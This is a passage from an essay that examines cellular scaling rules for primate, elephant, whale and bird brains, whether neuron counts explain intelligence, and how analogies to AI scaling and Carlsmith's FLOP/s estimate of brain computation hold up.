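| Nonneuronal cells | 11.3 | 16.0 | +42.4% |
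| **Rest of the brain, 118 g** | | | |
| Neurons | 0.62 | 0.69 | +11.3% |
| Nonneuronal cells | 7.2 | 7.7 | +7.8% |

The total number of neurons is close to the prediction, but the numbers for the three regions fit less well. The regional predictions add up to 101 billion neurons, rather than the 94 billion predicted for the whole brain, because the team fitted a separate line to each region and another to the whole brain. The human total is 15% below 101 billion.

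The human cortex has 27% fewer neurons than predicted, but the team still counts it as isometric because the other primates deviate from the rule by as much. The team calculated the percentage deviations of neurons and nonneuronal cells in all three regions for humans and the six other species. The human deviations fall within the same range as those of the monkeys and the galago.

This defence is better than it may sound, because the line was fitted only to the six species, and humans lie far beyond its end. If humans miss it by no more than those six do, that supports the rule. But the test is weak, because if ordinary primates fall this far from the line, data from six species can't show whether humans really have a quarter fewer cortical neurons than a typical primate brain of that size would.

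Chance variation among the four men does not explain the cortical shortfall well, because the 95% confidence interval for the average man runs from about 12.9 to 19.8 billion cortical neurons, below the predicted 22.4 billion. Either the prediction is too high, which is quite possible given how far it extrapolates, or human cortical neurons are less densely packed than the rule implies. Some counts from brain slices give 21 to 26 billion neurons for the human cortex, which would remove the shortfall. But the monkey counts came from ground-up tissue, and a comparison between species should use one method.

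The human brain can be called "isometric" in the sense that it is clearly built like other primate brains rather than like a rodent's. Its cortex has about 16 billion neurons where the primate scaling rule predicts 22 billion, but this gap is minor given that a rodent brain of 1.5 kilograms would have only about 2 billion cortical neurons. The word is wrong if it means that the human cortex packs its neurons exactly as densely as the rule for monkeys predicts. The rule predicts 18 million neurons per gram of cortex and the count is 13 million, so the human cortex has about 37% more tissue per neuron than predicted.

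The human cortex's share of all neurons also matches that of other species less closely than the papers' wording suggests. Azevedo and colleagues write that humans have 19% of their neurons in the cortex, as other primates and rodents do. Herculano-Houzel's review puts the share between 13 and 28% in 15 of 18 species. The exceptions include the squirrel monkey, at 41%, and her numbers for the owl monkey (442 million of 1,468 million) and the capuchin (1.1 of 3.7 billion) both work out at about 30%. Humans have a smaller share of their neurons in the cortex than these three monkeys, although their cortex makes up a larger part of the brain by weight. This is evidence against the idea that humans are special because they have an unusually large share of their neurons in the cortex.

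Lent's group later counted the neurons in five women's brains, which fit the rule less well. The rule predicts about 81 billion neurons for their average brain weight, but they averaged 67 billion, 17% fewer. Including them would put the human result further below the rule's prediction.

### Large for its body

The older argument that humans are exceptional doesn't use cell numbers at all. Elephants and several whales have larger brains than people do, so anatomists looked for a measure that would put humans first, and relative size provided one. In 1973 Harry Jerison introduced the encephalization quotient, or EQ, the actual mass of a brain divided by the mass one would expect for an animal with that body:

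$$\mathrm{EQ} = \frac{M_{\text{brain}}}{k\,M_{\text{body}}^{\,c}}$$

The constants *k* and *c* come from fitting a line to the brain and body masses of many species. An EQ of 1 means the brain is the expected size for the body. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* (2022) gives humans an EQ of about seven compared with other mammals and three compared with other primates. The measure is based on the idea that a larger body takes more brain to run and only the surplus is available for thinking.

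Herculano-Houzel objects that capuchins have much higher EQs than gorillas but do worse on cognitive tests. Her more basic objection is that the expected brain mass depends on which species are used to fit the line. For a 70-kilogram human, Azevedo and colleagues calculate an expected brain mass of 1,247 grams from their primate sample, which did not include the great apes, and 557 grams when they add the great apes. A human brain of about 1,509 grams is therefore either 1.2 or 2.7 times as heavy as expected. Adding the great apes also raises the body mass expected for a human brain from 77 to 216 kilograms.

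The often-repeated result that the human brain is only 10% larger than expected is based on the line fitted without great apes and a body of 75 kilograms. For a 70-kilogram body, the excess is 21%.

Azevedo and colleagues favour the view that great apes have unusually large bodies, rather than that humans have unusually large brains. In most primates, including humans, the brain makes up about 2% of body mass. Gorillas and orangutans have brains of about 500 grams, which is at most 1% of a 50-kilogram body and 0.5% or less in a male gorilla of 100 kilograms or more. Large males win social dominance, so evolution may have favoured bigger bodies in these species without a matching change in the brain. Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) suggests that diet may also have limited the size of apes' brains. She estimates that a billion neurons need about 6 kilocalories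 a day, so adding 60 billion neurons to an ape-sized brain would require another 360, which great apes probably can't get from their diet. On this account, apes used the energy from their food to grow larger bodies, while the human lineage used it to support more neurons, perhaps with the help of cooking.

It is hard to justify leaving out the great apes when deciding whether humans are typical primates, because they are our closest living relatives and a general rule for primates should include them. The great apes do seem to follow the rule for cells, even if their bodies are unusual. Herculano-Houzel and Kaas (2011) argued this from a partial count in *Gorilla and Orangutan Brains Conform to the Primate Cellular Scaling Rules*. Herculano-Houzel's earlier review describes the approach of counting the cells in the cerebellum of orangutans and one gorilla, then using the primate rule to predict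 the sizes of the cerebellum and the cortex. The predictions matched the real sizes. The figures of 28 billion neurons for a chimpanzee and 33 billion for a gorilla in her 2013 chapter are also predictions rather than counts of whole brains.

### Putting species on a family tree

A capuchin and a squirrel monkey resemble each other partly because they inherited the same traits, so ten close relatives tell us less than ten distant ones. An ordinary regression treats each species as separate evidence. Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, criticise the 10% result for ignoring shared inheritance. They used phylogenetic generalised least squares, which assumes that close relatives will deviate from the regression line in similar ways. When it predicts a value for one species, it gives the most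 weight to that species' nearest relatives.

Their data covered the brain-case volumes and female body masses of more than 200 living primates, along with extinct hominins, the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees. They removed all the hominins, including humans, and predicted human brain-case volume from body mass and position on the family tree. The average prediction was 438 millilitres, and more than 99.9% of the individual predictions fell below the actual value of 1,478, which is 3.4 times the average. A different version of the tree gave 431 millilitres. All the other hominins they tested were outliers too, and the least extreme differed from its prediction by 51%. *Homo erectus* females had about the same estimated body mass as modern women, 57 kilograms, but the species' brain case held 969 millilitres.

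The human figure of 1,478 millilitres is on the high side. It comes from 66 fossil skulls of our own species, while the measurements of modern brains that the same study uses elsewhere are about 1,250 to 1,270 millilitres. The two are not strictly comparable, because a brain doesn't quite fill the skull, but the basic result holds even with the lower figure, which is still nearly three times the predicted volume.

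Miller and colleagues' second criticism seems mistaken. They say that the 2009 paper by Azevedo and colleagues included humans in its regression, which would pull the line towards humans and hide how unusual they are. But Azevedo and colleagues state that their lines refer to nonhuman primates only.

They also found that two kinds of gorilla have a smaller brain or neocortex (the main part of the cortex) than their body mass would predict, and suggest that an increase in body size may be the reason. This agrees with the Brazilian group's view of gorillas. Humans can still be unusual, since a gorilla's brain can be much smaller than body mass predicts and a human's much larger.

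Their other results fit the idea of a scaled-up brain fairly well. When body mass was left out of the analysis, neither humans nor Neanderthals were outliers, because the brains of other primates range from under 2 millilitres in mouse lemurs to several hundred in apes. The human neocortex was not exceptionally large relative to the rest of the brain, although many people believe it is. The one shift in its relative size came long before humans, at the origin of the group that contains monkeys, apes and tarsiers. The same study found that the cerebellum grew relative to the rest of the brain on the branch leading to apes, but a later paper, *Phylogenetic comparative analysis of the cerebello-cerebral system in 34 species* (2023), found no statistical evidence that apes have relatively large cerebella and attributed the conflict to small samples and small differences.

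Miller and colleagues found that brain size relative to body size increased at an accelerating rate during human evolution. Their best model combined this acceleration with a steady trend towards larger brains, but it did only slightly better than a model with acceleration alone. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed the hominin fossil record and also found faster growth in the more recent lineages. They report that most of the increase happened within species rather than in jumps from one species to the next.

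None of this directly tests the number of neurons. A brain can be three times the size expected for its body and still have the number of neurons expected for its weight. The 2009 paper claimed both that the human brain has the number of cells expected for its size and that its size is as expected for the human body. The phylogenetic work undermines the second claim. Miller and colleagues suggest that future studies use the same methods to analyse neuronal composition.

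Herculano-Houzel chose not to correct for shared ancestry when fitting the cell rule. She argues that the correction would miss her question, which is how brain size reflects the number of neurons, regardless of what the species inherited in common. This isn't persuasive, because relatedness affects how much evidence eleven species provide about a slope, whatever the slope is used for. She makes a better argument in the 2013 chapter, where she points out that the exponent relating brain size to body size changes a great deal with the choice of primates, while the one relating brain size to the number of neurons hardly changes. A relationship that holds in different samples of species is less likely to be an artifact of shared ancestry, though an analysis on the family tree would settle the question more directly.

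### Glia in large and small brains

The isometric claim covers glia as well as neurons. If each has the same density in small and large primate brains, the number of glia per neuron must also stay the same. Azevedo and colleagues say it does, at about one nonneuronal cell per neuron in every primate they had examined. More recent evidence suggests that glial density is constant but the ratio is not.

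In *Conservation of glial density and cell-type ratios within a brain region across mammals* (2025), Pinto-Duarte, Bogue and colleagues counted glia in stained slices of particular brain regions from animals including mice, cats, macaques and humans. The anterior piriform cortex, which processes smells, had about 43,500 glia per cubic millimetre in all nine mammals compared, and humans fit the same trend as the others. In the entorhinal cortex, which is important for navigation, the density was also constant, at about 11,000. Glial density within a region therefore stays about the same across species, but it can differ fourfold between regions. Counting the cortex as a single block hides this difference.

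They also report that the number of glia per neuron rises with brain volume raised to the power of one quarter. For the neocortex they derive this in three steps:

- An earlier study found about 21,000 glia per cubic millimetre in every species it examined, so the number of glia under one square millimetre of surface is 21,000 times the thickness of the cortex in millimetres.
- The same study found about 100,000 neurons under each square millimetre, whatever the species.
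- Cortical thickness grows roughly as brain weight, *W*, to the power of one quarter.

Dividing the glia by the neurons gives

$$\frac{\text{glia}}{\text{neurons}} = \frac{21{,}000 \times W^{1/4}}{100{,}000} = 0.21\,W^{1/4}.$$

A brain twenty times heavier would therefore have about twice as many glia per neuron. Under the primate cell rule, with a constant density of glia and a cortical exponent of 1.077, a cortex twenty times heavier would have only about a quarter more glia per neuron.

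The second step is the weak one. In her 2013 chapter, Herculano-Houzel reports that the number of neurons under a square millimetre varies at least threefold among primates. If she is right, the derivation doesn't apply to primates. But Pinto-Duarte and colleagues also replotted older counts from the prefrontal cortex of primates, and the ratio there rises with brain size at about the quarter-power rate. They say that data from the isotropic fractionator follow the same law. The fits are loose (the exponent for the primate data could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.29), but they rule out a constant ratio.

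The disagreement may come partly from the size of the regions. Because the cerebellum has most of the neurons, the whole-brain ratio could stay near one while the ratio in the cortex climbs. The human counts don't resolve the disagreement. The 2009 rule predicts 4.4 nonneuronal cells per neuron in a human-sized cortex with its white matter, but the four men had only 3.8.

### Wiring, cell types and synapses

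The best-supported claim compares primates by the number of neurons in large divisions of the brain. The cortex, for example, is counted as a whole, so the proportions of its areas could differ between humans and monkeys without changing the total. Herculano-Houzel accepts that these proportions may differ, and cites evidence that humans have relatively more neurons in area 10, at the front of the brain, and more white matter in the prefrontal region.

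Even a human brain that followed the primate scaling rule exactly would not be wired like a monkey brain scaled up twentyfold, because long-distance connections don't grow in proportion to the number of neurons. Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues found that the number of cortical neurons with an axon running through the white matter increases only as *N*<sup>0.841</sup>, where *N* is the total number of cortical neurons. A cortex with ten times the neurons therefore has about seven times as many of these long-distance neurons, so a smaller fraction of its cells communicates directly with distant areas.

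The isotropic fractionator doesn't distinguish between types of neuron, and some types may differ between humans and other species. There is some direct evidence about glia. Pinto-Duarte and colleagues analysed the active genes in individual cell nuclei from one region of the temporal lobe, and found similar proportions of the three main types of glia in humans, chimpanzees, gorillas, macaques and marmosets.

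Synapses matter most for estimates of computing power, but counting nuclei does not measure them. The few studies that Herculano-Houzel cites suggest that the number of synapses per cubic millimetre is about the same across species. If so, the total number of synapses is proportional to tissue volume, not to the number of neurons. The human cortex has about 37% more tissue per neuron than the primate rule predicts, so it would also have about 37% more synapses per neuron than predicted.

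## Do more neurons make a more capable mind?

Neuron counts alone do not show what an animal can do. Herculano-Houzel proposes that mental ability across species follows the absolute number of neurons, regardless of brain or body size. Her later work emphasizes neurons in the cerebral cortex. On this view, people outthink elephants and whales because they have more cortical neurons, which is because primates pack their neurons densely and humans have the largest primate brain. Herculano-Houzel (2012) describes the human brain as "remarkable, yet not extraordinary" in the title of a later paper.

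### Brains of similar weight

Her case starts with a puzzle about brain size. According to an analysis she cites by Deaner and colleagues, absolute brain size predicts the cognitive performance of non-human primate species better than brain size relative to the body. But this pattern doesn't hold between orders of mammals. Cows and horses have brains four to five times as heavy as a macaque's, but macaques behave far more flexibly. The capybara's brain is also heavier than the capuchin's, but the capuchin is capable of much more.

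Neuron counts fit these cases better. The capuchin has more than twice as many neurons as the capybara, and about four times as many in the cortex. The owl monkey and the agouti, another South American rodent, also have brains of similar size, but the monkey has almost four times as many cortical neurons (442 million against 113 million). Hoofed animals resemble the rodents. Kazu and colleagues found 293 million cortical neurons in a pig whose brain was slightly heavier than a capuchin's.

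| Animal | Brain mass (g) | All neurons (billions) | Cortical neurons (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,509 | 86.1 | 16.3 |
| African elephant | 4,619 | 257.0 | 5.6 |
| Minke whale | 2,684 | 57.5 | 3.2 |
| Giraffe | 528 | 11.2 | 1.7 |
| Capuchin monkey | 52 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| Capybara | 75 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Pig | 58 | 2.2 | 0.3 |

The evidence about ability is much less solid than these counts, which all come from the isotropic fractionator. Among primates, brain mass and neuron number increase at nearly the same rate, so tests on primates can't show which of the two matters. Only comparisons between orders can separate their effects, and for those Herculano-Houzel relies on the general impression that monkeys are cleverer than hoofed animals, which she calls "anecdotally evident". It would be hard to devise a fair test for both capuchins and capybaras because they live so differently.

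Giraffes and rhesus macaques both have 1.7 billion cortical neurons, so the theory, taken literally, implies that they are equally capable. That fits badly with the contrast between monkeys and hoofed animals that the argument began with. Raccoons and brown bears might make a better test. According to *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, raccoons have twice as many neurons as expected for their brain size, while brown bears have only about a quarter of the cortical neurons expected for theirs. If neuron count determines capability, raccoons should do better than their brain size suggests, and bears much worse.

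### The elephant's cerebellum

An elephant's brain weighs three times as much as a human's. In 2005 Roth and Dicke estimated that African elephants have about 11 billion cortical neurons and humans 11.5 billion. They multiplied the volume of the cortex by the density of neurons in a few areas. The two counts are nearly equal, but Roth and Dicke thought intelligence depended on both the number of cortical neurons and the speed at which axons carry signals.

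In 2009 Herculano-Houzel calculated how many neurons an elephant's brain would have under each scaling rule. A rodent-like brain of that size would contain 23 billion neurons, 3 billion of them in the cortex. A primate-like one would contain 241 billion, with 62 billion in the cortex. Old measurements had shown that neurons are sparse in elephant cortex, so she speculated that the rodent rule would be closer and that elephants had far fewer neurons than people.

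*The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human total, but 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum. The elephant's cortex weighs more than twice as much as a human's but has only 5.6 billion neurons, a third of the human number. Its hippocampus, a structure essential for memory, has 37 million, while the human hippocampus and amygdala together have about 250 million.

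If ability depended on the total number of neurons, elephants should be far cleverer than people. The theory therefore works only if cortical neurons matter more than cerebellar ones. Its supporters did not make this change entirely to save the theory, since Roth and Dicke had singled out cortical neurons years earlier. But in 2009 Herculano-Houzel was still arguing from total numbers, and she counted the cerebellar circuits that work with the cortex among the sources of ability.

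Her group now has an explanation for the difference. Most mammals, including humans, have about four cerebellar neurons for every cortical one, while the elephant has about 45. The group suggests that the usual number works with the cortex and the surplus handles sensation and movement. The surplus probably serves the trunk. *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants* describes a trunk with about 90,000 separate bundles of muscle, and finds that African elephants have a relatively larger cerebellum than Asian ones, by about 15%. African elephants also pinch objects with the tip of the trunk, while Asian elephants wrap the trunk around them. This evidence is suggestive, but nobody has shown that the extra 200 billion or so neurons do nothing for thought.

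### How many cortical neurons does a whale have?

Whales challenge the theory more directly, because some researchers have reported very large numbers of neurons in the cortex itself. Counts from brain slices gave about 13 billion neurons in the minke whale, 15 billion in the harbour porpoise and more than 37 billion in the pilot whale. If the last figure is right, pilot whales have over twice as many cortical neurons as people. Kazu and colleagues had predicted about 3 billion, using the rule for hoofed animals, the closest living relatives of whales.

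In the 2025 minke whale study, a team that included Herculano-Houzel investigated the disagreement using the brain of one adult male, obtained during Iceland's whaling season. They cut the cortex of its right half into 148 blocks, counted the neurons in each block with the isotropic fractionator, and doubled the total. They found 3.2 billion cortical neurons, a quarter of the 12.8 billion in the earlier slice count and close to the 2.9 billion that the rule for hoofed animals predicts. The cerebellum had 54.2 billion neurons.

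The team attributes the earlier figure to sparse sampling. The researchers who counted neurons in slices had examined 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 sections and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. With roughly 20 counting frames per section, they averaged less than one neuron per frame.

This shows why the old estimate could be imprecise, but not why it should be four times too high. Counting 215 cells gives a random error of about √215, or 15 cells, which is 7%. Frames that are often empty don't raise the average if they are placed fairly. Uneven tissue makes the error larger, but sampling only the densest block of grey matter in the 2025 count would have overestimated the total about twofold, since that block had 4,510 neurons per milligram and the average was 2,367. The error could be larger if the frames also missed the sparse layers within the block. The team suspects that some other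 whale studies made this kind of mistake by giving too little weight to the thick, sparsely populated top layer of the cortex.

The two methods agree much better on the other cells. The slices gave 98 billion glia. The new count gave 133.5 billion nonneuronal cells, about a third of which the team assigns to blood vessels, leaving roughly 89 billion glia. So the grinding probably did not destroy many nuclei. The NeuN antibody could still have failed to label some whale neurons, which would then have been counted as nonneuronal. Even if this happened to all 9.6 billion missing neurons, they would make up only about 7% of the nonneuronal count, so the two glia estimates would still be close.

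The lower number is still more likely to be right, because it comes from a count of the whole hemisphere and fits the numbers for whales' closest relatives. It rests on one brain, but individuals usually differ by 20 to 50%, far less than the fourfold gap between the two numbers. Herculano-Houzel edits the journal that published the study, but took no part in its review. For the minke whale, the dispute doesn't affect the comparison with people, since both numbers are below the human 16 billion. The pilot whale could overturn the rule, and its figure of 3 billion is still only a prediction.

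The minke whale has 3.2 billion cortical neurons, which would rank it between monkeys and great apes, but the same team gives reasons not to judge its ability by that number alone. Its cortical neurons have shorter dendrites than a giraffe's and fewer of the small spines that receive signals from other cells. All of them also contain a protein associated with producing heat, compared with only about 35% of cortical neurons in hoofed animals. A neuron that uses much of its energy to keep the brain warm may have less left for processing signals.

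### Birds and dinosaurs

Crows and parrots are among the most intelligent birds, though their brains weigh around 20 grams or less. Slate Star Codex's *Neurons And Intelligence* explains that birds had to stay light enough to fly and evolved smaller neurons, so a small brain can hold a great many. According to the minke whale study, macaws have neuron counts in the same range as macaques and baboons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex in mammals.

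Birds provide some of the strongest evidence for the neuron theory. Their brains are tiny, so brain size can't explain their abilities. Their pallium also lacks the six layers of the mammalian cortex, so that layout can't be essential. How the neurons are organised may still matter, because ability correlates especially strongly with the number of neurons in the pallium's associative regions, which combine information from different sources.

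Dinosaur brain cells don't survive, so researchers estimate a dinosaur's neuron count by measuring the cavity in a fossil skull, assuming how much of it the brain filled, and choosing a living group whose scaling rule the animal might have followed. In 2023 Herculano-Houzel used this method to estimate that *Tyrannosaurus rex* had about as many forebrain neurons as a baboon. Critics replied in 2024 that its brain probably filled much less of the cavity than she had assumed, and that its neurons may have been as sparse as a reptile's.

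The choice of scaling rule can matter more than the measurements. For the elephant, the rodent and primate rules gave total neuron counts that differed tenfold and cortical counts that differed twentyfold. The primate rule came close to the true total and the rodent rule came closer for the cortex, so neither worked for both. Nobody can count a dinosaur's neurons to check which rule fits. Even with a correct count, we could infer little about how *T. rex* behaved unless neuron number predicts ability in its branch of the family tree, which nobody can test on the animal itself.

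### Differences between people

Among people, brain size correlates only weakly with scores on intelligence tests. Herculano-Houzel cites a study by Schoenemann and colleagues (2000) that found no significant correlation within families. Siblings share much of their background, so part of the weak correlation between unrelated people may come from something other than brain size. But one null result can't rule out a small effect.

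A larger human brain may not have more neurons. In preliminary data from Herculano-Houzel's laboratory, among rats of the same age, those with larger brains did not have more neurons. The number of neurons in the human cortex seems to vary a great deal between individuals. *The uniqueness of the human brain* summarises three studies in which the highest count was at least twice the lowest: 10 to 25 billion, 14.7 to 32 billion and 7.2 to 14.4 billion.

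That is as large as the difference between an average person and a gorilla, which probably has 8 or 9 billion cortical neurons. Some of the spread must be counting error, since neuron counts varied much less among the four men's brains that Azevedo and colleagues studied. But if these ranges are even roughly right, some people have barely more cortical neurons than a gorilla and are still clearly more capable.

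A rule that holds across species may not hold between people. Brain size varies by a factor of about 100,000 across mammals, but only by 10 to 50% within a species. Within that narrow range, other influences can easily hide the effect of neuron number. Herculano-Houzel thinks that differences between people depend more on the number and type of their synapses, which both genes and learning affect. But if wiring and learning can outweigh a twofold difference in neurons between two people, they may also explain part of the difference between people and gorillas.

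### From larger brains to larger networks

Some AI researchers have taken the scaled-up primate brain as a precedent for their own work. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The human brain has the same basic plan as other primate brains, and about three times as many neurons as a gorilla's.
2. Human abilities are far greater than a gorilla's.
3. The additional neurons explain most of that difference.
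4. Enlarging an artificial neural network is relevantly like adding neurons to a brain.
5. So enlarging a network, without redesigning it, can produce large gains in ability.

The argument works only if neurons explain the difference and networks grow the way brains do, but people who make it tend to leave out both claims.

Gwern, an independent writer on AI, used the comparison in *Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay about the language model GPT-3. The hypothesis is that sophisticated behaviour emerges when engineers train ever larger networks of a suitable design. Gwern writes that powerful networks are just enlarged weak ones, much as "human brains look much like scaled-up primate brains". This analogy takes up one sentence, and most of the essay's evidence comes from artificial networks. Chimpanzees manage most everyday activities with a smaller brain, but the essay suggests that a large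 one could be worth having because many important choices are rare, and slightly better judgement in those can decide whether an animal lives or dies.

In his talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever showed a graph of brain mass against body mass on which hominids follow a steeper line than other mammals, according to *An observation on self-play*. Maginative's *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods* reports that he was concerned about a shortage of new, high-quality training data and suggested that AI might also have to find a new way of scaling. Unlike Gwern's analogy with human evolution, which supports more scaling of the same kind, Sutskever's supports changing what engineers scale.

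Sutskever's graph doesn't show how ability grows with the number of neurons, because a brain can be large for its body and still have the usual number of neurons for a brain of that weight.

#### Is a human brain only a larger ape brain?

"Three times a gorilla's neurons" rounds up a ratio of 2.6, which relies on a predicted count of 33 billion for the gorilla. In the cortex, people have about twice as many neurons as gorillas, and gorillas have about three times as many as baboons, which have 2.9 billion. The step from baboon to gorilla is therefore proportionally larger than the step from gorilla to human, but the increase in ability looks much smaller.

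Herculano-Houzel has an answer to this. Neurons work in combination, so ability might grow exponentially with their number, or jump once it passes some threshold. If each of *n* neurons can be either on or off, the group has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible patterns, and tripling the neurons gives

$$2^{3n} = (2^{n})^{3}.$$

That is an enormous increase, but the number of possible patterns in a computer's memory grows the same way, and nobody expects tripling the memory to make a computer that much cleverer. The number of possible patterns doesn't measure how well a brain uses them. Herculano-Houzel admits that differences in ability are hard to quantify. Without a common scale, a curve or a threshold can fit almost any gap in ability.

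The wiring may also have changed, which a count of nuclei can't show. A thorough redesign of the circuits is unlikely, because the main expansion took place within about two million years, which left little time for one, and because evolution can add copies of an existing unit fairly easily. But small genetic changes in when and where neurons connect could still have large effects.

One place to look for such changes is the subplate, a temporary layer beneath the developing cortex where incoming fibres wait and form provisional circuits. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* (Judaš, Sedmak and Kostović, 2013) reports that in the middle of a human pregnancy the subplate is about four times as thick as the future cortex above it. Under some regions of the cortex it remains until about six months after birth, when the infant is already interacting with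 other people. The researchers propose that evolution reshaped human cortical connections largely through this layer. Testing this would require comparing human and ape fetuses, but in 2013 there were no microscopic data on how any great ape's cortex develops before birth.

#### Culture, language and a long childhood

Human abilities depend heavily on what earlier people worked out. For most of our species' roughly 300,000 years, people lived by hunting and gathering, with brains about as large as today's. An increase in neurons therefore can't by itself explain why people now build computers. Language lets people pass on what they learn, so a child can learn in years what took many generations to discover.

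Children also have longer to learn. Judaš and colleagues note that the human brain reaches its final size mainly by growing for longer, and not by growing unusually fast. They describe childhood and adolescence as stages of life that other primates lack. The brain takes about 44% of a five-year-old's resting energy, and other members of the group have to supply much of the food. (Brain growth may not be why these stages evolved. One theory that they favour holds that childhood allowed mothers to have more children, and that the extra time for learning was a secondary benefit.)

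All these changes happened in the same lineage as the increase in neurons, so we can't separate their effects by comparing humans with gorillas. The changes may also depend on one another. A human brain might achieve little without a longer childhood among people who talk, which might in turn be of little use to a gorilla. The number of neurons could then be necessary for human abilities but not sufficient.

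Language models receive a large share of human culture during training, so the cultural explanation is less of an obstacle for AI than it first appears. Gwern points out that people continually produce text and video that implicitly depend on logic, causality and history, and a network can learn from this material. But if culture accounts for much of the increase in human ability during evolution, gains in AI should depend on the data as well as the size of the network. A shortage of good data, which was Sutskever's concern, would then limit what a larger network could learn.

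#### Adding neurons and adding parameters

A bigger brain needs more energy. An adult human's brain uses 20 to 25% of the body's resting energy, compared with about 8% in monkeys and apes. *Evolution of the human brain* describes further limits from geometry and the physics of signalling. Judaš and colleagues ask why large brains are so rare if their advantages are so obvious, and their energy use is a large part of the answer. Natural selection tends to remove neurons that don't provide enough benefit to justify the energy they use, so the large brains alive today are mostly those in which other changes made the extra neurons useful. Engineers, by contrast, can enlarge an artificial network and find that it has gained almost nothing.

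Tripling a language model's parameters also does far less for it than tripling the number of neurons did for our ancestors. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times GPT-2's 1.5 billion, which is over four triplings. GPT-3 was a much better model, but the improvement was nowhere near four times the gap between a gorilla and a human.

This isn't surprising, since an artificial neuron is much simpler than a biological one. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* criticises Sutskever's 2024 talk for treating the two as equivalent. He used that equivalence to argue that a ten-layer network could do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second.

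Ilya Sutskever said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that AI was moving from an age of scaling to an age of research, and that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If he is right, people also have some advantage in learning that neuron counts don't measure and that adding parameters may not supply.

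## How is a cell count turned into operations per second?

To turn a neuron count into an estimate in FLOP/s, a forecaster must know how many synapses the neurons have and how often spikes arrive at them, and must decide how much arithmetic it takes to reproduce the effect of one spike. Joseph Carlsmith worked through these steps in his 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

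### The 2020 report and its verdict

Open Philanthropy wanted to know when AI systems might be able to do what people do, because the answer affects its grants for reducing the risks of advanced AI. The report grew out of arguments about the brain's computing power suggested by Dario Amodei, then one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists, and tried four methods. He relied most on the mechanistic method, which estimates the computing power needed to model the brain's cells and synapses well enough to reproduce its performance. Only this method starts from cell counts. The other three start from a brain region whose job a computer can already do, the brain's energy use, and how fast the brain moves information.

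He concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He put the probability that more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. These estimates allow almost a 50% chance that 10<sup>15</sup> is too low, possibly by a factor of a million. The probabilities express his personal confidence, since there are no observed frequencies to calculate them from.

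Carlsmith is a philosopher by training and calls his numbers back-of-the-envelope calculations. He gave weight to experts' intuitions, did not review the literature exhaustively, and found no consensus among neuroscientists. His experts were not a representative sample, and he suspected that those who agreed to talk to him leaned towards lower estimates of the computing power needed. They also disagreed about the burden of proof. Some started with a simple model that had worked somewhere and wanted evidence that it needed more detail, while others started with the full biology and wanted evidence that a given detail could be left out. With so little evidence, these different starting points can lead two people to estimates many orders of magnitude apart, even when they look at the same experiments.

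### From neurons to spikes at synapses

The mechanistic method rests on one idea about relevance. A process inside a cell can affect what a person does only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals can therefore ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry, and a model that does this for every relevant cell should perform as well as the brain. In symbols, Carlsmith's sum comes to

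$$F = N\,S\,r\,(c_{\text{spike}} + c_{\text{learn}}) + N\,c_{\text{fire}}.$$

*N* is the number of neurons, *S* the average number of synapses per neuron, and *r* the average number of spikes a neuron sends each second. Their product is the number of spikes that arrive at synapses across the whole brain each second. For each arrival, computing the effect on the receiving neuron takes *c*<sub>spike</sub> FLOP, and computing any change to the synapse takes *c*<sub>learn</sub> FLOP. Working out when one neuron fires takes *c*<sub>fire</sub> FLOP/s.

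Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a shorter summary of the work, lists the inputs in a few lines: about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike at a synapse, and 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each neuron. The lowest and highest values for the synapses give

$$10^{14} \times 0.1 \times 1 = 10^{13} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 10^{15} \times 1 \times 100 = 10^{17}\ \text{FLOP/s}.$$

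People had done similar multiplications for decades. The report collects examples by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Ray Kurzweil and the physicist Max Tegmark.

| Estimate | Synapses | Signals per synapse per second | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle (1989) | 10<sup>15</sup> | 10 | 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Bostrom (1998) | 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 100 | 10<sup>17</sup> |
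| Kurzweil (1999) | 10<sup>14</sup> | 200 | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Tegmark (2017) | 10<sup>15</sup> | 1 | 10<sup>15</sup> |

Bostrom also counted five bits for each signal, and the estimates define an operation in different ways, but most of the disagreement comes from the firing rate. At 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and one operation per spike, all four synapse counts would give between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. Carlsmith points out that such estimates don't independently support one another, because if the basic approach is wrong, they are all wrong.

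#### Synapses per neuron

Kandel's textbook gives an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, or 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> in the whole brain. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, puts the total at 1.8 to 3.2 × 10<sup>14</sup>, and Henry Markram, who led a large brain simulation project, uses 10<sup>15</sup>.

Synapses are much harder to count than cells. They start to decay shortly after death, and they are only 200 to 500 nanometres across, so researchers need an electron microscope to see them.

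#### Spikes per second

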